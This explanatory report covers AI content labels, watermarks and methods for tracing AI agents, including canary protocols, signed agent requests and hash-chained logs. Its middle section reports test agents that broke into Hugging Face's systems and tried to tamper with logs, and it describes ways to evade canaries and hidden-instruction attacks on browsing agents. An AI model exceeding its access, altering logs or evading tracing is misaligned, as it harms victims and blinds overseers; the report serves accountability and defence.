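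Labels helped people reject false claims illustrated by AI pictures, which they did 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But the groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a scale where 0 is guessing, they scored 0.41, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels.

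Hana's photograph from Gaza is an example of a human-made picture with a false caption. An accurate AI labelling system would have left it unlabelled, and some viewers might have believed the caption more as a result.

Psychologists first found the implied truth effect in studies of fact-checking warnings. When only some false stories carry a warning, people find the others more believable. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

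The evidence that AI labels have this effect is mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found signs of it with pictures, but note that *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, an earlier study, did not find it with headlines. They suggest that pictures and text may affect people differently. In their experiment, people were also worse at rejecting false claims with AI pictures when some labels were missing or wrong. That is worrying for a platform like Instagram, which left most of the AI posts in Indicator's audits unlabelled, because labelling some fakes may make the unlabelled ones more credible.

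People can also misread signed records. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), an experiment funded by C2PA, tested indicators like C2PA's own. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants confused the credibility of the media with the credibility of the indicator. A genuine photograph could therefore look fake if a website recompressed it and broke its credential.

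Despite these results, platforms have reason to keep labels. Three-quarters of the participants who saw them wanted them on real platforms, and a small gain against AI fakes is worth having. But platforms should word each label to make clear that it describes how a picture was made and that the caption may still be false.

### Cases in which a mark had consequences

Documented cases are few, and most ended in a correction. Full Fact exposed the crowd picture. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* reports that fact-checkers at Snopes used SynthID on July 8, 2026, to show that AI had generated the picture of Senator McConnell in hospital. The Intercept mentions another success, involving a fake photograph of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro under arrest. None of these watermarks identified the person who made the picture.

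The World Privacy Forum describes a media company that announced it had verified a video with a process that included Content Credentials. The company later had to admit that a social media user had misleadingly edited older, unrelated footage into the video.

The clearest court case involved a visible label. In a rental dispute in Hubei, China, a plaintiff's representative submitted photographs that still had the words "generated by Doubao AI" in the corner. Doubao is a popular Chinese chatbot. The judge rejected the evidence and formally admonished the person responsible, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Submitted in Chinese Court Case* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents.

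The court didn't need the label to identify the person responsible, because the person who had submitted the photographs was already in front of the judge. The same was true in a California housing dispute, where the judge also spotted the fake without a mark. OECD's *AI Deepfake Evidence Submitted in California Court Leads to Case Dismissal* (2025) reports that Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed unnatural faces and voices in a video and dismissed the case. Marks are most useful in settings like these, where someone has already vouched for the content and the only open question is whether it is fake.

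Ordinary evidence can also lead to a person without help from a mark. A man in Singapore could face ten years in prison over a fake picture of a saltwater crocodile at a reservoir, according to TechSpot's *A man could face a decade in prison* (2026). He allegedly made it with Gemini and sent it to a colleague. A SynthID check could connect the picture to Google's tools, but the colleague could say who sent it.

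Knowing who is responsible doesn't guarantee consequences. The White House posted the picture of Levy Armstrong crying from its official account and didn't deny that someone had altered it. A spokesperson replied "The memes will continue" when The Intercept asked about the post.

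## How can an agent's action be traced after the fact?

Someone harmed by an AI agent may have a detailed record of what it did and still not know whose agent it was. This happened to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026.

### How two investigations met

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study and had informed law enforcement, but it didn't know which model drove the agent. It thought the attacker might have bypassed the safeguards on a hosted model or used an open-weight model that had none. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and that it had been testing their hacking ability internally.

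OpenAI's technical report, from August, shows how the two companies got from one announcement to the other:

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | Recorded the agents' actions and shut them out | Ran the test, unaware that the agents had reached Hugging Face |
| 16 | Announced the intrusion | Had not yet connected it with the test |
| 17 | Heard from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asked whether the breach had affected its data |
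| 19 | Still didn't know which model was involved | Received an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | Replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials | Found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left elsewhere, and got in touch |
| 21 | Worked with OpenAI on the investigation | Announced that its models were responsible |

The credentials were in an account that the agents had used for storage on another company's service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about them, Hugging Face said that an intruder had already taken two of them, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail because OpenAI discovered its responsibility while asking for help with a cleanup.

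Credentials are long, distinctive strings, and these appeared in both companies' evidence, so they linked the two investigations by accident. OpenAI was investigating only because the agents had disturbed its own systems after Hugging Face shut them out. At first, nothing about the July 19 alert pointed to Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, the two companies might have taken much longer to compare evidence.

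Better records on the victim's side wouldn't have been enough to identify the account behind the attack. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. The company recovered the agents' own logs from an outside machine they had used and matched them with its platform's logs. It could then follow the attack step by step, but a list of commands doesn't include the account's name. Investigators also shouldn't take an agent's logs on trust, because Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents in the same test tried to tamper with logs.

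The hosted AI models that Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse the attack commands, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

Some accountability followed quickly once the two companies had made the link. OpenAI shut down the test, stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and published a long explanation. It also had strong reasons to cooperate, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive praising the company's cooperation. In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier raised the separate question of whether anyone should face charges.

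### What each side can see

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use "agent attribution" for the general problem of starting from something an agent did and finding the operator responsible for deploying it. This is difficult because the victim sees messages, requests or damage but not the model session or account that produced them, while the provider sees accounts and sessions but not their effects on other people's systems.

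An investigation can start from the account that ran the agent or from the harm the agent did. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had found itself, in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty targets. A provider that finds the misuse itself already has the account and has to work out who was harmed. Hugging Face had to work from the harm back to the account, and it didn't know whom to ask.

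Starting a trace from the provider's side is faster when it works, but the provider has to notice the misuse first. A harassing message or a flood of requests to a small website may look ordinary in a provider's logs. An operator can also split the work among several providers. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies, so each provider could see only part of the campaign.

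Human attackers leave the same gap, which police have long filled by combining records from platforms, banks and network companies. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for single incidents, but they worry about volume, because each case needs its own investigation across several organizations and agents can cause incidents much faster than people can investigate them.

In many of those incidents, the agent's operator will not have intended any harm. One of their examples is an agent told to reduce cancellations, which finds that guilt-laden messages work and begins to harass customers. In another, a web page contains hidden instructions that turn somebody's browsing agent against a third party. Tracing the action would then lead to the agent's operator, although someone else planted the instructions. A fair investigation starts by finding the account, but it may need to go further.

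### What a provider's logs contain

An agent works in a loop. Its software sends the model a prompt with the task and everything that has happened so far. The model returns the next action, such as opening a web page. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

If the model is hosted, every turn of this loop passes through the provider. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider logs each call with its input, output, time, session identifier and account. Such a log can show much of what the agent did, because the model proposes each action and usually reads the result. But the provider sees only what the operator's software sends, so it can't confirm that an email went out or that a web page really contained the text in the prompt. It also has no quick way to find which of its sessions matches a stranger's complaint.

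These logs don't last long. According to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), OpenAI keeps API logs for 30 days by default and keeps none for customers with "zero data retention" terms. Hugging Face and OpenAI would have met the 30-day deadline, because they made the link 11 days after the first recorded action. But a romance scam victim may take months to realize what happened, and by then the provider would probably have deleted the logs needed to trace the session.

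Operators can keep their own records for longer. Darinor recommends that the software around the model save what the model saw at each step, why it picked a tool and whose authority it acted under. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes how to record whether a change to a company's Amazon cloud account came from an engineer or from a coding agent on the engineer's laptop. Claude Code, Codex and similar tools already leave a session identifier where the programs they launch can read it. The company's sign-in system can pass that identifier to Amazon's activity log. If an agent deletes a storage folder, the company can then look up the session in which it happened.

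This works because ordinary coding agents don't hide, as Steele points out. It helps a company to hold its own agents to account, but an outside victim still needs the company's cooperation and its name. Internet standards engineers are also working on traceability, which had a session at their recent San Francisco meeting, according to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

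### Planting something for the provider to find

Chocron and colleagues propose a deliberate way to connect the two halves, which the stolen credentials connected by accident. Someone places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in content the agent will read. If the agent passes that content to a hosted model, the canary appears in the provider's log next to the account.

Besides the operator, the agent, the provider and the victim, the protocol needs an authority. This could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or another organization that the provider has agreed to deal with. Victims report to the authority, so that providers don't have to judge requests from the public. The protocol then runs as follows:

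1. The authority decides from the victim's report whether the operator is probably trying to avoid being traced, and chooses a type of canary.
2. It places the canary where the agent will read it and notes the time when the agent does so.
3. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to the provider.
4. The provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and finds the account behind any match.
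5. The provider warns the operator, restricts or suspends the account, or gives the authority the account details under the appropriate legal process.

The second step is easy if the agent is already talking to the victim, because the authority can put the canary in a reply. Otherwise, the authority has to guess where the agent will go next. An agent that checks the same page every hour is easy to predict, one working through a company's staff list is fairly predictable, and one that attacks a certain kind of organization is much less so. The authority leaves canaries in likely places and sets up alerts that go off when, for instance, something opens a particular file.

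Agents of people who have done nothing wrong may also read a planted page. Giving each visitor a different canary would reduce the risk of tracing the wrong agent.

### Exact-text and meaning-based canaries

The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a customer-service message. Six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion codes, so a chance match in a short window is unlikely. The provider only has to search for the string. Chocron and colleagues call this a lexical canary and consider it sufficient when the operator isn't trying to hide, as with the harassing customer-service agent and most other accidents.

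A careful criminal could run software that rewrites everything before the hosted model sees it. This might remove a random code, and losing the code wouldn't hinder the criminal. A semantic canary relies instead on the meaning of the content. It could be a combination of topic and tone on a phone call, or signs that a web page belongs to a small local business, a charity or a hobby group. Paraphrasing tends to preserve these features, and a small AI classifier can look for them in the provider's logs.

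A single such feature would match far too many innocent sessions, so the authority uses several. From a list of *n* features that each appear fairly often in ordinary content, it picks *k* at random, keeps the choice secret from the operator, and plants them. The provider reports a match if it finds at least *m* of the *k*.

The secret choice is what makes this hard to evade. Even an operator who knows the whole list doesn't know which features matter today, or which page or caller is the trap. The software therefore has to suppress features in everything the agent reads. If it always suppresses *s* of the *n* features, it escapes when at least *k* − *m* + 1 of the planted ones are among them, and the chance of that is

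Σ C(*s*, *j*) × C(*n* − *s*, *k* − *j*) / C(*n*, *k*), summed over *j* from *k* − *m* + 1 up to *k*,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. In one of the tests the list had 28 features, and the provider needed five of the seven planted. With those numbers, and a classifier that never misses, the formula gives:

| Features suppressed everywhere | Chance of escaping |
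|---|---|
| 7 of 28 | 22% |
| 14 of 28 | 81% |
| 24 of 28 | 100% |

An operator who can suppress half the features on the list will therefore usually escape. Chocron and colleagues argue that suppressing them would ruin the agent, because it needs the information they carry. A scam agent that can't tell whether the caller is frightened or bored will respond badly, and a hacking agent that can't tell what a site is for may fail to find a way in. The protocol's strength against criminals depends on whether this argument is right.

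The operator could also have the agent ignore any page that seems to contain five or more of the 28 features. In the same test, that rule would have discarded 63% of ordinary pages, while the provider, which knew which seven features counted, wrongly matched 3.8%.

### How the canaries did in tests

The two versions of the paper report different experiments. In both, the researchers used three kinds of agent:

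- Chat agents held simulated conversations, from customer support to scams and harassment, which a small open-weight model had written.
- Web agents read real web pages, 10,000 of them in the earlier version, after the kinds of cleaning that such agents commonly do.
- Hacking agents tried to solve 15 practice challenges, each on its own small web server, within 20 turns.

The first three rows below come from the earlier version and the last from the later one. A dash means that a combination has no comparable result.

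| Agent and canaries | Found with no evasion | Found after rewriting | Found after rewriting by software that knows the list | Unrelated sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, exact text | about 100% | about 20% | – | about 0% |
| Chat, 7 of 20 features needed | about 100% | over 97% | – | about 1% |
| Web, 3 of 5 features needed | nearly 100% | – | 82% | none in about 7,000 |
| Hacking, 5 of 7 features needed | 100% | 97% | 84% | 3.8% |

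Exact-text canaries work almost perfectly until something rewrites the text. On web pages, canaries that the authority put in the visible text survived most kinds of cleaning, while those in hidden parts of the page often disappeared before the text reached the model, even when no one was trying to evade detection.

One experiment gives strong evidence that evading canaries ruins an agent's performance, while another gives thin evidence. In the hacking challenges with exact-text canaries, the agent succeeded in 23 of 45 attempts without interference, but in only four when software tried to strip out everything that looked like a canary. Even then, about three-quarters of the canaries in file names got through, because the agent needed the file names.

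In tests of meaning-based canaries on the same challenges, the agent solved 46% of attempts on pages without canaries. Planting canaries without rewriting moved that figure to between 21% and 50%, depending on how many features the researchers used. With so much noise, any further drop in success from rewriting is hard to measure. Success fell in the expected order for three of the four feature counts tested, but for the fourth it was higher with the best-informed rewriting than with none. Chocron and colleagues attribute this to having only 28 attempts for each figure.

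A second copy of the agent's own model, which has only nine billion parameters, did the rewriting. A better model might remove more canaries and damage less of the content. Criminals with such a model would still have to pay to run it on everything their agents read, and if it were good enough, they might not need a hosted model.

### False matches and the cost of searching

A provider may have a great many sessions open at once, so even a false match rate of 3.8% can produce many false matches. With 10,000 sessions in the window, about 380 innocent ones would match. Chocron and colleagues want the provider to rank the matches and give a short list to human reviewers, rather than have the protocol trigger automatic penalties. Even so, 380 is too many for the reviewers to treat each as a suspect, and examining each one intrudes into a customer's work.

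Repeating the trap would reduce false matches. Suppose the authority plants a fresh random set of features three times and the provider looks for sessions that match every time. If false matches were independent, 10,000 sessions would produce about 14 after two rounds and fewer than one after three. They wouldn't be fully independent, because a session full of varied web pages would tend to match repeatedly. Requiring all three matches would also reduce the share of guilty sessions found from 84% to about 60% if the operator knows the list.

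Results are better for chats. In the later version of the paper, the researchers set each feature's false alarm rate at 0.5% and tested 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations. With nine features planted, a provider that required only two to match would find 92% of marked conversations, even after rewriting by software that knew the list of features. If the features occurred independently, about nine unrelated conversations in 10,000 would also match by chance. Requiring four would make chance matches negligible, but the provider would find only 47% of the marked conversations. An authority investigating a fraud might accept the additional false matches, but a court should want the four-feature test.

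Searching for exact text is simple. In tests on between 2,000 and 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the text as tokens, the form in which models receive it, was about twice as fast as searching letter by letter. Searching a window with 13 million sessions would take about a thousand times as much work as the largest test, though a provider could split the work among many machines. The provider only has to search the sessions in the time window, not its whole archive, which keeps the task manageable.

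Meaning-based canaries take more computation, because a classifier has to examine each session. The provider can run the classifier on the stored text, or on some of the model's internal calculations if it saves them for a while. Companies already run similar classifiers for safety monitoring.

### Where the protocol stops

The protocol covers only agents that call a hosted model. The model can be proprietary or open-weight, as long as a company runs it and logs the calls. If an agent's operator runs the model on private hardware, there is no provider's log to search, so the protocol fails, as content marks do. For now, many serious attackers use hosted models because those models are the most capable and the easiest to set up.

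The authority also has to show content to the agent while the agent is still active, and the study didn't fully test the harder case of guessing where an agent will go next. If an operator spreads a campaign over many sessions, accounts or providers, the authority would have to combine many separate results.

The protocol depends on the provider to preserve its records, search them faithfully and not tip off the operator. It also assumes a relationship with providers that Hugging Face didn't have in July. If Hugging Face had planted a string during the intrusion and asked the main providers to search for it, OpenAI could perhaps have stopped the agents by July 13 instead of a week later. But those agents were OpenAI's own, running in a research test and not on a customer's account, so a search of customer accounts alone would have missed them. Any agreement with providers should require searches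 to cover internal runs.

The most serious objection is that a tool for finding harmful agents could also be used to identify people by what their agents read. A government could plant a unique phrase in an article on a dissident website, then ask a provider which accounts' agents had read it, exposing people who had never been accused of anything. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many an authority can make, and keep a record of them for audit. These rules are sensible, but they depend on who decides what is legitimate, as does the disclosure of a photographer's certificate. A provider could also refuse to search for anything planted in published material and consider only private exchanges with the suspected agent.

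### What a watermark would add

Chocron and colleagues doubt that watermarks can solve this problem. A watermark in a model's output shows which model wrote it, but an investigator needs to identify the account, which only the provider's records contain. The protocol therefore sends a signal to the model for the provider to find.

That is right about text watermarks like Claude's. But a watermark could sometimes identify which provider the authority should ask, which the canary protocol doesn't do. If an agent has sent a victim several long emails, a detector might find Claude's mark in them, and the authority could then start with Anthropic. This could work even if the agent had gone silent, when a newly planted canary would be useless.

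Watermarks would help trace text from some agents but not others. Anthropic marks Claude's text everywhere, but OpenAI lets developers choose whether to turn on the watermark in its programming interface, which many agents use. An operator planning a fraud has no reason to turn it on. Many agents' messages are also too short to check, since detection is already unreliable at 200 tokens.

Code is even harder, as Meta's experiments with short programs showed. An agent's scripts are often shorter than those programs, and a throwaway script may have no comments, which is where Anthropic expects most of Claude's mark to be.

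Developers often make an agent's model more predictable, which weakens a watermark further. Chocron and colleagues ran their hacking agent at a temperature of 0.2. At that setting, the software raises each token's probability to the fifth power and rescales the results, so two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at about 88% and 12%. In this example, the text needed for reliable detection rises from about 280 tokens to about 1,500, according to the one-layer formula for SynthID-Text.

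### Watermarking the choice of action

In principle, a provider could also hide a watermark in what an agent does. When an agent could reasonably open either of two files first, or check a price before or after a delivery date, a secret key could determine the order, just as it determines the choice between equally likely words in watermarked text. Over many choices, the pattern would become detectable, regardless of how the agent worded anything.

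The same formula shows how many choices this would take:

| How the agent chooses | Chance that two draws agree | Choices needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely actions | 50% | 256 |
| One action 95% likely, another 5% | 90.5% | about 7,100 |

A run of 20 agent turns, as in the hacking challenges, would be far too short for reliable watermark detection. Even if every turn were a 50-50 choice between two actions, the expected z-score would be about 1.1, which unmarked behaviour would reach or exceed about one time in seven. The Hugging Face intrusion, with 17,600 recorded actions, was long enough in principle. If every action had been a choice between two options with probabilities of 95% and 5%, the expected z-score would have been about 6.

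The detector would also need to know the context of each choice, because the key biases the agent's choices depending on what came before. A victim who sees only some of the actions can't reconstruct that context. A victim whom the agent called once, or whose account it emptied in three steps, also has very few actions to test.

Most commands and form entries leave an agent no choice of wording. To delete a particular file, it has to name that file, and to send money, it has to enter the right account number and amount. Sampling gives the same result every time, so these entries carry no watermark, however many the victim collects. A free-text box, such as "reason for your request", allows some choice, but people and agents usually write only a sentence there.

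An agent has little choice about the exact text of a command or form entry, which can help an investigator. An unusual file name or a particular account number makes the text distinctive, and the model probably wrote it. The provider's log may therefore already contain it, both in the model's output and in later prompts. A victim who kept the exact entry and the time could ask an authority to have the provider search for it, without having planted anything beforehand. The search would fail if the operator's software filled in the number, if thousands of agents used the same command, or if the provider had already deleted the log.

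## Can agents carry signed credentials and records, as files do?

Searching a provider's logs helps only after the harm, and only if investigators know which provider to ask. An agent could also show a signed credential before a website lets it act, and the software around it could keep a signed record of what it does. Both use the cryptography behind Content Credentials and share some of its weaknesses. But a website can turn away an agent that has no credential, while people rarely refuse to look at an unmarked picture.

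### Giving each agent an identifier

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action to the agent that took it and to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea in more detail, proposing a separate ID for each instance of a system (roughly, each chat session or agent run), much as each aircraft has its own tail number. The ID would combine a unique string with information about the instance, such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created. A C2PA statement could point to such an ID but isn't one itself.

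Those links between agents matter most for accountability. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a scammer's agent creates sub-agents at several companies, and each sub-agent makes scam calls. The telephone company records a sub-agent's ID with every call. Police can then trace a call to the sub-agent's provider, and from there to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might be able to do the same by tracing internet addresses, so here IDs would mainly save time.

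A recipient can rely on an ID only if nobody has altered it on the way, its stated author wrote it, it belongs to this instance and not another, and the recipient trusts the author. Existing cryptography can help with the first three conditions, but not with trust in the author. Even a trusted author can make a mistake, so a valid signature on an ID, as on a Content Credential, doesn't guarantee that the contents are true.

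### One signed request, from the key to the decision

Web Bot Auth, a standard that several large agent companies have begun to use, identifies the service that sends an agent's requests rather than a single run of the agent. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a draft on September 1, 2026. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the rules. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Sandor Major works at Google.

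Until now, websites have mostly recognised a bot by the name it gives itself, which any program can copy, or by its internet address, which cloud companies share among customers and reassign. Suppose instead that a person asks an agent to book a restaurant table, and the agent's company signs its requests:

1. The company creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory at a reserved address on its own website.
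2. When the agent is ready to contact the restaurant's site, its software signs the request. The signature covers the site's domain name, the location of the key directory, and the times at which the signature starts and stops being valid.
3. The software sends the request with three extra fields: the signature, a list of what it covers, and the directory's location.
4. The restaurant's site, or a service such as Cloudflare that sits in front of it, fetches the directory, finds the matching key and checks the signature. It can save the directory for later requests.
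5. If the signature verifies, the site applies its own rules. It may let the agent book, limit how many requests it can make, or refuse it.

The result shows someone with a key from that directory signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the booking. A company can also abandon its directory and start another, because the design is meant for honest services that want websites to recognise them.

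The smallest permitted signature covers the site's name but not the page or the content of the request. Anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). Such reuse hardly matters for a restaurant, but a bank should require the signature to cover the full address and the content as well, which the standard allows. Otherwise the signature can't show whether the agent asked to transfer $500 or $5,000.

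A site that wants to use the signature in a dispute months later must also prove whose key made it. The site learned this by fetching the key directory over a secure connection, but it has no proof of that visit to show a court, and the company may since have replaced the key and removed the old one. An independent archive of key directories would help.

### Who signs and who checks

Few agents identified themselves reliably in 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven of the 30 published a stable name and range of internet addresses that sites could check. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. The developer of another, Browser Use, advertised that it could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented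 practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI.

More companies have since started signing:

| Service | What it signs |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Its outbound requests |
| Google-Agent | Some requests, as an experiment |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which runs other companies' agents | Browser traffic, with one key for the whole service |
| Meta's Muse | A small share of requests, since about October 12, 2026 |

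Meta did not announce that it was testing a signed ID for its Muse agent. The bot-detection company DataDome noticed the test, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). Cloudflare validates signatures across its network, and Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support. Google advises websites to keep relying on address checks and treat its signatures as supplementary.

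How precisely a signature identifies an agent's operator depends on whose key made it. Amazon uses one key for the whole AgentCore service, so a site harmed by an agent learns only that the agent ran on AgentCore and has to ask Amazon for the customer's name. Amazon plans keys for individual customers, which would make the customer quicker to trace. The signature also doesn't show that a model was involved, because an ordinary script can use an agent's identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes.

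### Stating who authorised what

Web Bot Auth deliberately leaves out users and permissions, so other credentials have to cover them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "Log in with Google" buttons. It proposes giving the agent a credential separate from the user's, with a statement of the agent's permissions that a service can check.

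*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, describes how a service could use such a credential. Before any action that matters, the service checks the signature of the company running the agent. It then checks that the permission given by the person the agent acts for covers this exact action and has not expired or been cancelled. Finally, it applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a new request for the person to confirm. If every check passes, the service acts and issues a receipt, which the person can use to challenge what the agent did.

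Payments were an early use for the same kind of signed request. In October 2025, Cloudflare worked with Visa and Mastercard on schemes that use it for purchases by agents. Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank later completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands.

Cloudflare also argued, in a paper of November 5, that websites see the agent but not the person behind it, and so bear the losses when someone disputes an order or abuses a password. Its Hashed User ID lets a site act against one abusive account without shutting out everyone who uses the same agent, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). This is a sensible arrangement for accountability, provided that the company running the agent keeps the user's name and courts can ask for it. It is less private if every site sees the same code for the same person, because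 sites could then match their records.

### Signed records of what an agent did

A credential check at one site doesn't record what the agent did elsewhere, so operators also need logs. A common way to protect a log is to store a hash of each entry in the next entry and sign the newest entry. If someone later changes the third of ten entries, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth, and the log fails verification.

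A signed, hash-chained log of an agent's actions proves that the holder of a key signed the entries in this order and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the entries are true or that the list is complete. The log still verifies if the operator's software never recorded an action, or if the operator drops the last two of ten entries and signs the eighth as the newest. An operator can guard against this shortening by regularly sending the latest hash to an independent time-stamping service, because a shortened log would then lack an entry whose hash an outsider already held.

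An operator's signature can't reveal an action the operator never recorded, but the other party's records might. Suppose a shop signs a receipt for every order and sends it to the person. An investigator can compare the receipts with the operator's log to find orders the log leaves out. The operator can't alter the shop's receipts and would find it hard to deny the orders. This works only when the other party issues receipts, which a hacking victim doesn't.

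Agents have tried to tamper with logs, so separate software should write them, and the agent shouldn't have access to the records or the signing key.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) introduces software that checks an agent's actions against written rules before, during and after they happen. The software records which rules applied to each action, the results of the checks and its response. When several agents share a task, the records link each action back through the agents that delegated it. Besanson simulated a purchasing task with 50 random starting points, and the software never let through a purchase that broke an absolute rule, as long as the checks made no errors. He presents this as a controlled test of the mechanism, not as evidence about real purchasing. He also warns that if the rules miss a kind of harmful action, the system will be "auditable against the wrong specification".

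### C2PA manifests for agents' work

Some companies are extending Content Credentials to agents. In May 2026, the watermarking company Digimarc announced a server that agents' software can call to sign files, check them, and record both steps. According to Help Net Security's *Digimarc adds provenance, audit, and verification controls for AI agent workflows*, the server attaches a C2PA manifest only if the agent's identity, the file's integrity and the timing of the request meet set criteria. Customers can add a watermark in case the metadata is lost.

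Signed credentials suit agents that pass files to one another. If one agent drafts a contract and another sends it out, the second can check that the draft came from the expected agent and that nobody has changed it.

Content Credentials work less well for actions that don't produce a file, such as making a bank transfer or deleting a folder, because there is nothing to attach a manifest to. The agent's software could write and sign a description of the transfer, but the manifest would protect that description from tampering whether or not it was accurate.

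### Dividing responsibility along a chain

Harm from an agent often involves several parties, and each may have done its own part correctly. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, give the example of add-on "skills" that each pass a safety review but break regulations when one agent combines them. They argue that reviewing components separately can't catch such violations, and that records should let investigators measure each party's contribution, trace it through what actually happened, and step in before the damage is irreversible.

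They define a party's causal contribution to a harm as

κ = Pr(harm, as things happened) − Pr(harm, if that party's decisions were removed or neutralised).

A party's share of the responsibility is proportional to κ if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining share falls to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring.

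Suppose a travel company's agent uses an outside developer's booking skill and sends a customer's passport details to the wrong hotel. Suppose also that the chance of this was 90%, but would have been 10% if the skill hadn't requested the passport details, and 50% if the travel company had required a person to approve messages. The developer's κ is then 0.8 and the travel company's is 0.4, so if both could have foreseen the leak, the developer bears twice as much responsibility. The formula doesn't determine how much responsibility to leave for institutions.

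It can also assign no responsibility to either of two causes when each was enough to produce the harm. Suppose the travel company's email software would have attached the same details even without the skill. Removing either one alone leaves the leak just as likely, so κ is zero for both, and institutions bear all the responsibility. Courts have long dealt with harms that have two sufficient causes, and would probably not accept that result.

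Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe κ directly. Investigators would have to estimate it from execution records or by replaying the task with one part changed, which requires good records from every party. Unlike with a photograph, some of those parties may be competitors who are reluctant to share their records.

### Refusing agents that have no credential

Loosemore's rule for software that presents itself as an agent is "No signature, no entry." A bank can adopt such a rule on its own, before most agents have credentials, because it loses only the business that the refused agents would have brought. The rule also gives agent companies a reason to start signing. By contrast, a viewer who rejected every picture without a Content Credential would reject almost every picture on news sites.

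Whether a business will want to refuse depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose it earns *m* on each honest transaction and loses *L* on each fraudulent one, and that a share *f* of the transactions by agents without credentials is fraudulent. Refusing them all pays when *fL* > (1 − *f*)*m*, or

*f* > *m*/(*m* + *L*).

The figures below are illustrative.

| Business | Earned per honest transaction | Lost per fraudulent one | Refusing pays when fraud exceeds |
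|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | $5 | $100 | 4.8% |
| Bank that has to refund victims | $0.50 | $1,000 | 0.05% |
| Messaging service whose users bear the loss | $0.01 | $0 | Never |

The messaging service has no financial reason to refuse, though a scam agent may find its victims there. Some sites profit from agents' visits. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) cites a Digiday report from July that Time had begun serving ads to AI agents. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in August and made identity optional. A site that has already been paid has less reason to check the customer's identity.

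A law could give the messaging service a reason to check agents' IDs by making it bear some of the loss, or could simply require the checks. Without such a law, refusing agents that lack IDs protects businesses much better than it protects the people agents contact through those businesses.

### Agents that pass as people or run at home

The calculation also depends on the site's operator knowing that the visitor is an agent. Most web requests carry no signature, and most people's browsers will never send one. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is no evidence that the sender is a machine, a person or someone evading a check. A site that refused every unsigned request would turn away its human customers.

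An agent can avoid the demand for a credential by posing as a person. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching content for a user works "just like a human assistant". Researchers are trying to recognise undeclared agents from technical traces in their traffic, in papers such as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) and *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026). Their methods produce only an estimate, as AI-detection software does for pictures.

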